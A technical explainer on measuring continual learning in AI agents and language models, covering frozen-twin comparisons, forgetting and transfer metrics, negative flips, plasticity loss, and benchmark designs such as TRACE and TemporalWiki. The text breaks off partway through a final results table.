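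Because the changes are planned, Asawa and colleagues can also separate the gain on the first task after each change, when the agent has only older experience to draw on, from the gain on the tasks that follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did best on the first measure. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no gain on that measure, and its gains came on the later tasks. The first measure rests on very few tasks, since a sequence with one migration has only one question immediately after it. Still, the coding company could make the same split whenever it adopts a new framework, and it would have a whole day's tickets to average before the first update.

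### Separating weights from memory

If the coding agent keeps notes as well as updating its weights, comparing it with a frozen copy that has the old weights and no notes measures the combined effect of both kinds of learning. To separate the two effects, the company can run four copies on the same tickets, one for each combination of old or new weights with or without the saved notes.

Mirtaheri and colleagues took an agent that had learned in both ways apart like this. On the xarray bug fixes it scored:

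| Success rate (%) | Empty memory | Kept memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 13.4 | 23.6 |
| New weights | 32.1 | 43.8 |

The 13.4% comes from the main experiment, so it is only roughly comparable with the other three figures. The new weights add 18.7 points when the memory is empty and 20.2 when the agent keeps its memory. Memory adds 10.2 points to the old weights and 11.7 to the new ones. The two gains are nearly additive, so it makes sense here to attribute one to the weights and the other to memory. The agent had already trained on these tasks, though, so some of the gain may come from memorised answers.

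On AppWorld, the effects of training and memory weren't additive. The trained adapter did worse than the frozen model when neither had the memory, but better when both had it. Training had improved the agent's use of the transcripts in its memory. A company that tested only with an empty memory would conclude that the training had failed.

Results from the copy with old weights and kept memory need careful interpretation, because the agent wrote some of that memory using its new weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which tests whether memory is portable between models, cites a finding that a model can score lower with another model's memory than with none, because the notes also contain the other model's habits. Two checkpoints of one agent are much more alike than two different models, so the effect is probably smaller here. But if this copy scores badly, the notes may be useless, or the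 old weights may be unable to use them. The company can find out which by running a copy with the old weights that keeps its own notes from the start of the stream.

Evaluators can also test an agent's memory one entry at a time. Huang and Ma deleted individual entries and compared the agent's later performance with and without each. In the four systems they examined, between 12% and 33% of the entries made later work worse. An adapter has no separate entries to delete, so the company can measure the gain from a night's update but can't easily trace a loss to one session.

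### When the twin stops being a fair comparison

A twin frozen in January gets steadily more out of date. If the company adopts a new framework in April, the January weights will handle it badly, and the learning agent's gain over the twin will grow even if nightly training has only just kept up. The gain is real, but by June it is no longer useful for the company's decision, because nobody would seriously consider going back to January's weights. The realistic alternatives are to retrain once on recent sessions or switch to a newer model. Fallah and colleagues argue that a single round of training couldn't keep up with an attacker that adapts, which is plausible, but their main results don't include a model trained only once.

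A second, more recent frozen copy helps show when the agent improved. If the learning agent passes 62% of June's tickets, the copy from the end of May 61% and the January copy 58%, then 3 of the 4 points come from training up to the end of May and only 1 from June's. The company might then decide that monthly updates are enough.

The two agents' actions also change the tasks they face. The learner's patches go into the real codebase, so by June the twin is working on code that the learner wrote. If the learner has added good tests, they help the twin as well, and the comparison understates the gain from learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) treats this as a distinct kind of change, in which whatever an agent leaves behind becomes part of its next task. In its experiments, agents that learned beat the untrained model at every length of task chain, although success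 rates fell for all of them as the chains grew.

The engineers also adapt, but only to the learner, because they can't see the frozen copy. Over six months they learn to phrase requests so that the learner gets them right. The frozen copy receives the same requests, which makes the learner's gain look too large. The engineers also answer the learner's questions and correct its first drafts, while the frozen copy gets no replies. This mostly limits the comparison to first attempts that an automatic test can grade. Fallah and colleagues' attacker poses the same problem because it adapts as the model improves, so the learner and the frozen copy may face different attacks.

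Benchmarks avoid most of this by resetting the environment between tasks. In the bug-fixing domain, every bug comes in a fresh copy of the code as it stood before the developers' fix. A company can do the same for single tickets by saving the repository when each ticket arrives. This method can't measure effects that build up over months. Measuring those requires separate groups of users, some of whom stay on the old model.

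The twin needs no training, but running it on every ticket roughly doubles the cost of doing the work. Running it on a sample is cheaper and still fair if the tickets are chosen at random rather than by an engineer, but it takes longer to give a precise result. In the paired example, the standard error after $n$ tickets is about $31/\sqrt{n}$ points. At 50 tickets a day, a twin that runs on all of them reaches a standard error of 1 point in 20 working days. A twin that runs on a tenth of them has a standard error of about 3 points after the same 20 days, which is too large to detect a gain of 4 points, and needs 200 working days to reach 1 point. Because the twin never changes, the company can also run it later, when computing is cheap, as long as it has saved the repository and tools as they were.

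An average gain can conceal losses. If 70% of tickets are bug fixes, where the learner is 10 points ahead, and 30% are database migrations, where it is 10 points behind, the overall gain is still 4 points. The company can detect the loss by calculating the gain for each type of ticket, but only for types that engineers still request. Once they stop asking for migrations, the measured gain is the same whether the agent keeps that skill or loses it. To find out, the company needs to give every checkpoint the same fixed set of test items.

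## Tabulating checkpoints against tasks to measure forgetting and transfer

A probe set is a fixed set of test items that stays out of training. The coding company might write one for bug fixes, one for new features and one for database migrations. The scores go into a table, $R$, with a row for each checkpoint and a column for each probe set. $R_{i,j}$ is the score on probe set $j$ after update $i$, and row 0 is the starting model.

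*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed such a table for models that train on one task after another. Suppose the coding agent trains on bug fixes, then features, then migrations. Bold marks each task's score just after the agent trained on it.

| Score (%) | Bug fixes | New features | Migrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0: starting model | 40 | 30 | 20 |
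| Row 1: after bug fixes | **70** | 35 | 22 |
| Row 2: after features | 62 | **68** | 30 |
| Row 3: after migrations | 55 | 60 | **72** |

The final average is the mean of the last row. With $K$ tasks,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_{K,j} = \frac{55 + 60 + 72}{3} \approx 62.3$$

Backward transfer compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after the agent trained on it:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left(R_{K,j} - R_{j,j}\right) = \frac{(55-70) + (60-68)}{2} = -11.5$$

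The negative sign means forgetting. The formula leaves out migrations because no later training could have damaged them. Forward transfer measures how much earlier training helped with a task before the agent trained on it:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\left(R_{j-1,j} - R_{0,j}\right) = \frac{(35-30) + (30-20)}{2} = 7.5$$

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtracted the score of a randomly initialised network, which makes sense for a network that starts with no skills. A language model already has many skills, so *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* subtracts row 0 instead, as this section does.

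Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from a task's best earlier score:

$$F_j = \max_{1 \le i < K} R_{i,j} - R_{K,j}$$

Scores fall from their best by 15 points on bug fixes and 8 on features, an average of 11.5, which is the same size as the backward transfer. The two measures differ when a score keeps rising after the task's own training stage. In Chaudhry and colleagues' example, a task's score is 70 after that stage, then 80, 60 and 50. Backward transfer is −20, while the drop from the best score is 30.

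The best earlier score is partly luck, though, especially with many checkpoints. Suppose a skill doesn't change, but its measured score varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of 30 independent scores will be about 4 points above the true level on average, so the formula will give about 4 points of forgetting when there was none. Rerunning the best checkpoint on the probe set and using the second score removes most of this error.

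Published figures also need care because papers use the same names for different formulas. *FreeMOCA* (2026) defines forward transfer as the plain average of all scores on tasks the model hasn't trained on yet, with no baseline subtracted. For the table above, that gives 29 instead of 7.5, and an agent whose scores never changed from row 0 would get 23.3. Its backward transfer averages over every later checkpoint, not just the last, and comes to −10.3. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines forward transfer as the score just after training on a task minus the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. This can't be calculated from the table, which has no scores for separately trained models.

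### What the averages leave out

An agent that learns nothing won't forget anything either. If every row were 40, 30, 20, backward transfer would be zero, which looks better than −11.5, but the final average would be 30 instead of 62.3. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report a similar case, in which they trained 20 small separate networks, one for each of 20 tasks in recognising rotated digits. These networks couldn't forget, but they averaged 56%, against 86% for the paper's main method.

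So the evaluator should also report how many points each update added on its own task, here 30, 33 and 42. Chaudhry and colleagues also compare the score just after training with that of a reference model trained on all the data so far at once, and call the shortfall intransigence. These measures don't determine how much forgetting is worth accepting for a given amount of learning.

The final average, like the average gain, can hide a loss in one skill. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found such losses in ordinary model releases. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 across four subjects combined but got worse at physics, and Qwen 3 beat Qwen 2.5 but got worse at law. The simplest remedy is to print the worst column next to the average.

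The table also needs columns for skills that no update tries to teach, because an agent can lose far more on these than on the tasks it was trained on. These skills have no score "just after training", so the evaluator compares later scores with row 0. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Llama2-7b-chat on a series of classification tasks. The model lost only 2.3 points on those tasks, but fell 19.6 points below its starting level on four general tests with five worked examples in the prompt.

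### Choosing checkpoints in a continuous stream

The worked table has a separate stage for each task, but a day's tickets mix bugs, features and migrations. No checkpoint comes just after the migrations, so backward transfer has no natural baseline to be measured from. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often, so that the table has more rows than tasks and each column becomes a learning curve for one task.

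Whether a model appears to have forgotten a task can depend on which checkpoint the evaluator tests. In one of Jiang and colleagues' runs, a model's score on an object-counting test dropped to 67% of its starting level after the second training task but had risen to 122% after the fourth. An evaluator with only one of those rows could report serious forgetting or a substantial gain, depending on the row.

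Drops in accuracy can be much shorter than a training stage. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, trained an image classifier on 20 tasks in turn, mixing in stored images from earlier tasks to limit forgetting. They recorded the lowest accuracy that each earlier task reached after the model had learned it. These lows averaged 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 training steps and 0.5% when they tested after every step. Accuracy then partly recovered, so tests at the end of each task showed little sign of the drop. De Lange and colleagues call this drop and partial recovery the stability gap.

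If an agent updates while people are using it, they will experience these dips. The nightly coding agent's users see only the final checkpoint from each training job. But a job that trains on one day's sessions is short, so it could end before performance recovers and leave engineers with a bad checkpoint the next morning. Every checkpoint that reaches users therefore needs at least a small probe.

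De Lange and colleagues define windowed forgetting, which needs no task boundaries and so can be used for streams without stages. It is the largest drop from an earlier score to a later one within a set number of consecutive tests. If five nightly scores are 70, 72, 60, 68 and 69, the first and last differ by only 1 point, but windowed forgetting is 12, the drop from 72 to 60. Like Chaudhry and colleagues' measure, it exaggerates noise because it picks out extremes.

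The coding company could reasonably test a few hundred items every night and run the full table every month, with extra full rows just before and after a known change, such as a new framework or a different update rule. It should save every checkpoint so that it can fill in missing rows later. If migrations scored well on the 1st and badly on the 30th, the company can test the checkpoint from the middle of the month, then the one from the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. It will find the night of the drop in about five tests, provided the score fell once and stayed down.

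Over a long stream, some correct answers also change. An agent that has learned to stop calling an outdated function may score lower on an old test item that expects it. In its test on Wikipedia facts, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* separates facts that changed between monthly snapshots, which the model ought to update, from facts that stayed the same. Only a drop on the unchanged facts counts as forgetting. The coding company could likewise keep a column of items whose answers don't depend on the current state of its code.

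### Items lost and items won

Even a single column can hide a lot. Suppose two checkpoints both score 80% on the same 1,000 items:

| | New checkpoint right | New checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint right | 740 | 60 |
| Old checkpoint wrong | 60 | 140 |

The table $R$ records 80 both times, but 60 things that used to work have stopped working. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these negative flips. An engineer who relies on one of those 60 will notice its failure, and the 60 new successes elsewhere won't do much to make up for it.

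Yan and colleagues divide the negative flips by all items, which gives a rate of 6%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the items that the old model got right, which gives 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. Yan and colleagues also compare the number of negative flips with the number expected if the two models' errors were independent. The new checkpoint fails 20% of all items, so it would be expected to fail 160 of the 800 items the old model got right. The actual 60 is 37.5% of that, a ratio that can be compared across models with different error rates.

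Negative flips are common even when nothing is wrong with the update. Two image networks with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, both scored 78.3% and differed on 10.4% of the test images. Yan and colleagues found that starting from the old model's weights, as the nightly job does, still produces flips. In language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when an update improved accuracy less. This pattern may not apply to nightly updates, even though their gains are usually small, because the experiments replaced one base model with another, which is a much larger change than a single night's training.

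Sheng and Lu studied five updates between successive releases of open models, all of which raised average accuracy. On a set of short programming problems, the old models had solved between 121 and 296, and the new ones failed between 17 and 40 of those. In a problem from another set, $n$ cars drive in each direction along a road and the program has to count the collisions. The old model correctly returned $n^2$, and the new one returned $n(n-1)/2$. The old model's confidence poorly predicted which problems the new model would fail, so the evaluator has to run the new model on them.

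A flip can also be chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Cacioli asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points, with 306 questions reliably improving and 254 reliably getting worse. The cut-off for "reliably" was lenient enough to count a move from 5 correct answers in ten to 7, which sampling alone could easily produce. Still, the median change among the Qwen questions that met the cut-off was 9 answers in ten, so most of those changes were probably real.

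With the Llama models, Cacioli also compared single answers with the ten-run results. The single answer flipped on 329 questions, but 83 of those had not reliably changed. It did not flip on 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. Some of this mismatch may come from different sampling settings in the two tests. For the coding agent, it is sensible to rerun flipped items several times on both checkpoints before investigating them.

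On multiple-choice tests, some of the items counted as lost may be ones the old checkpoint had only guessed correctly. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. Under that assumption, with four options per question, the old checkpoint's 200 wrong answers in the example are three quarters of its guesses, so it guessed on about 267 items and got about 67 right by luck. The correction multiplies those 67 by the new checkpoint's overall error rate of 20%, which removes about 13 of the 60 lost items.

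This may be far too little. If the new checkpoint guesses on the same 267 items, it will miss about 50, or three quarters, of the 67 that were guessed correctly before. Nearly all the apparent forgetting could then be luck. Tests that run the agent's code largely avoid this problem, since a random guess rarely produces a working program.

### Lost ability or lost access

An agent can fail an item it still knows how to solve. Harmon and colleagues describe models that, after extra training on code, would answer a question about a US president and then continue into program code, which made the answer hard for a grader to extract. The easiest check is to read some of the failures and grade them again with a more tolerant program. If the score recovers, the agent has kept the skill but lost the output format, which is still a fault if other software depends on that format.

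The next check is to put a few worked examples in the prompt, in case the agent no longer recognises what kind of task it has. This helped with Harmon and colleagues' coding models. But it is not a reliable test of lost ability, because training can also damage the agent's ability to use examples. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with Llama2-7b-chat, scores on the general tests fell by 4.5 points without examples and by 19.6 points with them. They concluded from the models' internal activity that most forgetting happened because the models activated the wrong procedure for a task, even though the right one survived.

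Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built a more direct test. They trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birthdays and employers. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and afterwards to answer questions about another 20,000 invented people. Within 150 training steps on the new people, accuracy on the old ones dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

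Zheng and colleagues checked whether the model had lost the facts by copying it at various points, training each copy briefly on half of the old questions, and testing it on the other half. The two halves shared no answers, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored near zero. Copies made during the collapse scored nearly 100%, and those made at the end still scored 96%. The model had kept the facts but stopped producing them in response to the old questions, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

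This test is harder to interpret for a coding agent because practice on half of the migration items can teach a general method for the rest, whereas birthdays in one half of the data can't be inferred from those in the other. The company should therefore give the starting model the same brief training. If that model reaches the same score, the recovery may only show that migrations are quick to learn.

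Either way, engineers can't use the skill until someone repairs it, but recoverable forgetting is much easier to fix, though it may not stay recoverable. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) finds that training on a narrower range of data quickly suppresses old behaviour, while noise from the updates slowly wears away the internal representations behind it. The paper covers supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Even so, a skill that brief training restores in June might not come back in December, so the company would do well to repeat the test.

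### Whether the agent can still learn

After enough training, a network can also become worse at learning anything new, even if it remembers its old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) with a sequence of 2,000 image tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and was then tested on new pictures of both. The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports scores of 89% on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th, which is about what a simple linear model achieves.

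These scores correspond to the bold diagonal of $R$, since each is a task's result just after training on it. Backward transfer wouldn't reveal the problem and could even improve, because a network that learns less from each task has less to forget.

On a real stream, a falling diagonal may only mean that the tasks have become harder. To account for this, Dohare and colleagues ran a second experiment in which a network learned 100 kinds of image, five at a time, and compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same data. At first its earlier training gave it an advantage, but by the end it was 5% less accurate than the new network. Retraining a large language model from scratch would cost far too much, but a company could retrain from the model's original checkpoint.

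A cheaper method uses a probe task that never appears in the stream. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained small language models on eight languages in repeated cycles. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese for a fixed number of steps, recorded its error along the way, and threw the copy away. They then compared the area under each error curve with the area after the first cycle:

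$$100 \times \left(\frac{\text{AUC}_k}{\text{AUC}_1} - 1\right)$$

A larger area under the error curve means slower learning. If three evenly spaced error readings are 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5 after the first cycle, and 3.0, 2.3 and 1.7 after a later one, their sums are 6.5 and 7.0, so the area has grown by about 8%.

All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. Those with 5 and 12 million weights, excluding embeddings, declined right after the first cycle, and one with 83 million declined only after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, first improved by more than 1.5%, presumably because the other languages helped. The measure combines this help with the ability to learn, so the result could stay flat if one fell while the other rose.

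The coding agent is probably a long way from this point. One cycle used 40 billion tokens. At 50 tickets a day and 100,000 tokens per ticket, the agent would take about 22 years to train on that much text. But the agent's model is far larger, its update rule may be different, and the number of updates could matter more than the amount of text. The company could check once or twice a year by training copies of the current and original checkpoints on the same unfamiliar programming library for the same number of steps and comparing how quickly they learn.

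## How benchmarks for continual fine-tuning are built

To fill in a table of each checkpoint's score on each task, an evaluator needs training material in a known order and a test for each part of it. A company can take both from its own logs. Researchers who compare update rules want every rule to train on the same material, so they build a benchmark, a fixed series of stages that each have training data and test items. They run all the tests on the model after every stage.

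### The main design choices

The designer first decides what changes from one stage to the next. The stages can be different kinds of work, such as finance questions followed by biology questions. The work can also stay the same while specific facts change, or while the data drifts slowly, as the wording of company reports does over the years. In the design closest to real deployment, the agent's own earlier actions alter the environment. The type of change affects what the model should retain. A model that moves from finance to biology should keep what it knew about finance, but when a fact changes, it should drop the old answer.

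A short series of stages takes little compute but may miss damage that builds up slowly. The order of the stages can also affect the result. Eight stages have 40,320 possible orders, and most benchmarks use only one. *MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and Zhan, 2026) ran eleven training strategies on ten biomedical datasets in eight orders and reported computing time along with the scores.

The right test data for a training stage depends on whether the stage teaches a skill or a fact. If a coding agent trains on 500 bug fixes, it should be tested on different bugs, because the skill should carry over. If it learns that a library has renamed a function, the test questions should cover that same function in new wording, because the agent can't work out the new name from studying other renamed functions. A good benchmark also tests things that no stage teaches, to check whether training has damaged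 the agent's other skills or knowledge.

The methods also need comparable compute budgets, and there is no neutral unit for measuring them. Two methods may take the same number of training steps while one also generates eight practice answers per example. Hours on a given machine include that work, but they favour whichever method has the faster code.

### Early benchmarks for language models

Wikipedia is a convenient source of facts that change. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) built *TemporalWiki* by comparing monthly copies of English Wikipedia from August to December 2021 and keeping only the new and altered text. The result was four stages of roughly 350 million tokens each, compared with about 4.6 billion in a full copy. For the tests, they compared copies of Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and sorted the facts into changed and unchanged.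 The process needs no human labelling, so anyone can extend the benchmark with later months.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million weights, and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. In the first month, training on the altered text alone lowered perplexity on changed facts from 365 to 284 but raised it on unchanged facts from 386 to 409. Training on the entire new Wikipedia took about 24 hours instead of 2.5 and barely changed either figure. The best compromise over the four months was K-Adapter, which freezes the model and trains an added module. In the first month, it lowered the two perplexities to 297 and 340 in about two hours. These perplexities are very high because the test items were bare strings of subject, relation and object, so the direction of a change is more informative than its size. *TiC-LM* (2025)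 later scaled up the approach to simulate large-scale training on web pages.

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) looked for loss of ability outside the training tasks. They trained models on five writing tasks in one fixed order: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, giving explanations and writing headlines. After each stage, they tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Their forgetting score is the percentage drop from the starting model's score, averaged over all stages. For example, if a test score starts at 40 and falls to 36 after the first stage and 32 after the second, the drops are 10% and 20%, and forgetting is 15%.

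On general knowledge, forgetting rose with model size, from 9.5% for a model with 1.1 billion weights to 18.4% for one with 7.1 billion. But the questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The small model fell from 27.2% to 23.8%, and the large one from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both ended up near chance, and the large model fell further because it started higher, which Luo and colleagues also suggest as an explanation. A test can't measure much forgetting if the starting model scores barely above chance, because the score has little room to fall.

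*TRACE*, from the same year, was a larger effort to separate the effects of training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, were concerned that models had already seen the usual datasets in earlier training. They picked eight less familiar ones, including central-bank statements, council meetings, Chinese social-media posts, Python code and arithmetic, with 5,000 training examples each. On top of the final average and backward transfer, they report three separate scores for general ability, instruction following and safety. Each is the average change from the starting model over $M$ tests that are not part of the training:

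$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(R_{t,i} - R_{0,i}\right)$$

After all eight stages, the general ability of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model, was down by only 2.6 points. The individual tests give a very different impression:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 26.1 | 3.5 |
| Reasoning | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| General knowledge | 46.6 | 46.4 |
| Common sense | 76.2 | 76.5 |
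| Reading | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Questions in other languages | 23.5 | 33.2 |

The model lost most of its maths, and gains in reading and other languages nearly hid this in the average. The 13-billion-parameter version fell from 43.1% to 2.1% on the same maths test. (The paper's abstract gives its starting score as 28.8%.)

The format of the training data was probably one cause. The answers in the arithmetic stages were numbers with no working. Reasoning improved after the school-science stage, where the answers came with explanations, and declined after the others. When Wang and colleagues added worked reasoning to the training answers, maths scores were 12.7 points higher than with ordinary training, although some of that gain may come from using fewer examples. Mixing in a tenth of the earlier data gave the best results on the eight training tasks but left the smaller model's maths score at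 3.0%, so anyone choosing a method by its scores on those tasks would have missed the loss.

Instruction following also got worse under all three training methods. In the safety test, GPT-4 compared answers from before and after training and rated most pairs as ties. But the test had only 178 prompts, all about hateful speech, so it can't support a broad conclusion about safety. Researchers still use the benchmark. *SAE-FD* (2026), for example, tests a new training method on the same eight tasks.

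### Eight methods on one schedule

Early benchmarks mostly tested one kind of change, with methods that update weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods across several kinds of change. All it requires of a method is a rule, $U_k$, that turns the previous version of the system and the new training data into the next version:

$$\theta_k = U_k(\theta_{k-1}, D_k)$$

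The rule can change weights, rewrite the prompt or attach an extra component. Every method in the main comparison starts from Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, with its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off.

Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, change only the text in the prompt. GEPA tests revised instructions and keeps the ones that score best, while ACE maintains a playbook. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO change all the weights. Cartridges compresses training material into a small block of stored numbers that the frozen model processes before each question. In-place TTT is a form of test-time training that resets between inputs.

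The methods called SDFT and SDPO here differ from the originals. This version of SDFT uses the checkpoint from the end of the previous stage as the teacher, without giving it a demonstration. SDPO trains the model to prefer its better-scoring answers to its worse ones, without the token-by-token feedback that Hübotter and colleagues use. The results are therefore weak evidence about the original methods.

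The budgets are also only roughly equal. Each weight-updating method makes one pass through 500 examples, in about 16 training steps. But SDFT, GRPO and SDPO also generate eight answers per example, or 4,000 per stage, and Cartridges trains on 8,192 synthetic conversations.

| Setting | What changes | Stages | Training data | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three domains | Kind of task | 3 | 500 examples per stage | 50, 128 and 68 questions |
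| Wikipedia | Particular facts | 3 | 500 changed facts per stage | 50 changed and 50 stable facts per stage |
| Company filings | Slow trends | 6 | About 500 filings per year | 50 filings per year |
| Web apps | Whatever the agent has done so far | Chains of 1 to 10 steps | Recordings of earlier attempts | 30 Gmail chains per length |

In the domain setting, the model had to learn to call software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three. SDPO ended above its starting level on finance and biology. Cartridges and In-place TTT hardly learned the new tasks. Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may be the model forgetting the format.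 The researchers also tested each checkpoint during training and carried forward the one that did best on the current task, which probably inflates the scores slightly.

### Facts that change and facts that don't

For the second setting, the researchers used copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February. For the methods that update all the weights, they used 500 changed facts per stage as training data. They then tested these methods on changed facts and on a set of stable facts left out of training. They present the stable set as an advance on TemporalWiki, but Jang and colleagues had already tested unchanged facts.

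SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 after the first stage to 0.15 after the third. GEPA did best on changed facts, at 0.24 in the final stage, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO was the best of the weight-updating methods. On changed facts, it averaged 1.6 points above the starting model, peaking at 6.2 points above it in the second stage, and its score on stable facts didn't fall as it learned.

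The paper takes these results to mean that methods which stay close to their earlier behaviour resist new facts and corrupt old ones. Its own follow-up experiment weakens this. Many edits to Wikipedia only reformat a list or clarify a name, so the researchers removed the error-prone types of fact and had a language model discard cosmetic changes. They also gave partial credit. If the right answer is "Buenos Aires" and the model answers "Buenos", all of its words are right but it has only half of the answer. The usual way of combining the two, called F1, gives

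$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

The first version counted any score of 0.5 or higher as fully correct, while the cleaned version records a score of 0.67 as 0.67. On the cleaned data, SDFT and SDPO did almost no damage to stable facts. SFT and SDFT also learned almost nothing new, while GRPO and SDPO reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's untrained baseline. Because the data, questions and scoring changed together, it's unclear which change removed the damage. It's too early to reject self-distillation for updating facts.

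The changed facts may have a more basic problem. The paper lists 50 test facts separately from the 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, a model trained only on the 500 could not have learned the answers to the 50, so any improvement must come from something else, such as learning to answer in the expected form.

### Slow trends and web apps

The third setting uses annual reports that US companies filed from 2015 to 2020. The model processes a report of 10,000 tokens or more and predicts whether the company's share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. Before training, it was right about half the time. The researchers trained the model on one year after another, and after each year they tested it on past and future years.

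SDFT stayed at about 50% on past years and climbed to about 62% on future ones. Cartridges stayed at 55% to 58% on both. GRPO got worse on both, presumably because a share price can rise after a bad report, and training then rewards a wrong reading of the report. GEPA and ACE also did badly on future years. GEPA's revised prompts contained general advice on financial analysis that would have applied in any year.

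SDFT's 62% is less impressive than it looks. It is the last "future" score in a series ending in 2020, so it can only cover that year's 50 filings, which means 31 correct predictions. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. A model that always answered "up" would also beat 50% if most of those shares rose. This is a real possibility, because at a higher learning rate GRPO started giving the more common answer every time.

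In the fourth setting, an agent works in copies of web apps such as Gmail, and each step depends on the one before. It might create a label, rename it, and then apply the renamed label to a particular email. A program checks the state of the app after each step, so the agent gets no credit for just claiming to have finished. A chain of steps counts as a success only if every step passes.

The researchers tested just two methods here. An ACE playbook raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The smaller Qwen3-8B completed no chain longer than one step until the researchers fine-tuned it on successful recordings from stronger models. It then completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% (2 out of 30) of ten-step chains.

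Some of the fall in success on longer chains comes from errors compounding. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 35% of ten-step chains. More importantly for a benchmark of continual learning, the model was fine-tuned beforehand on recordings of other models, and its weights stayed fixed as it worked through a chain. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an agent can keep updating its weights on its own experience. The playbook did come from the agent's own attempts, but the researchers had no separate test set for it.

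No method did best in every setting. SDFT was strongest on the three domains and did well on the filings, but did badly on the first Wikipedia test. GRPO was the best weight-updating method on changed facts, but got worse on the filings. The paper concludes that different kinds of change call for different kinds of update. This is plausible, but with tests this small, the rankings would differ between settings even if the methods were equally good. An accuracy near 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. GEPA's large rise and fall on finance is probably real, but GRPO's average gain of 1.6 points on changed facts could easily be noise. The coding company would do better to compare a few update rules on its own tickets than to pick the method that did best in any one setting.

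### Writing facts one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) reduced each stage to a single fact. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a model with 4 billion weights on twenty of them, one after another. Each fact got its own LoRA adapter, which they merged into the weights before training on the next fact. Inventing the facts gave the test a clear floor and ceiling. The original model answered 4% of questions correctly without the relevant fact in the prompt and 91% with it.

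Some questions test whether the model can recall the fact, either directly or in other words. Others require it to apply the fact, combine it with other knowledge, or contrast it with what normally happens. One example is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that answers only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes lenient grading but fails strict grading, because its answer leaves out what happens to the vessel. The difference between the two scores measures how often the model can state a fact but can't use it.

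The researchers trained either on the same statement repeated in two formats, or on 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked about it and drew out its consequences. Lenient accuracy just after training on a fact was 26 to 28 points above strict accuracy with repetition, but only 3 to 4 points above it with varied examples. Training on repeated statements for eight times as long did not consistently improve results on the harder questions.

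By the end of the sequence, the model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly under strict grading, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46% correctly. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%. Three kinds of distillation fell in between, at 13% to 31%, although they used the same varied prompts. This is roughly the reverse of what Shenfeld and colleagues found when they taught a model skills. In their work, self-distillation preserved more than supervised training did. The methods differ in detail, but a company shouldn't assume that the best rule for teaching skills is also the best for teaching facts.

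In another experiment, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact, then ten more, and varied the two kinds of training separately. Strict accuracy on the first fact at the end was:

| (%) | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0 | 47.8 |
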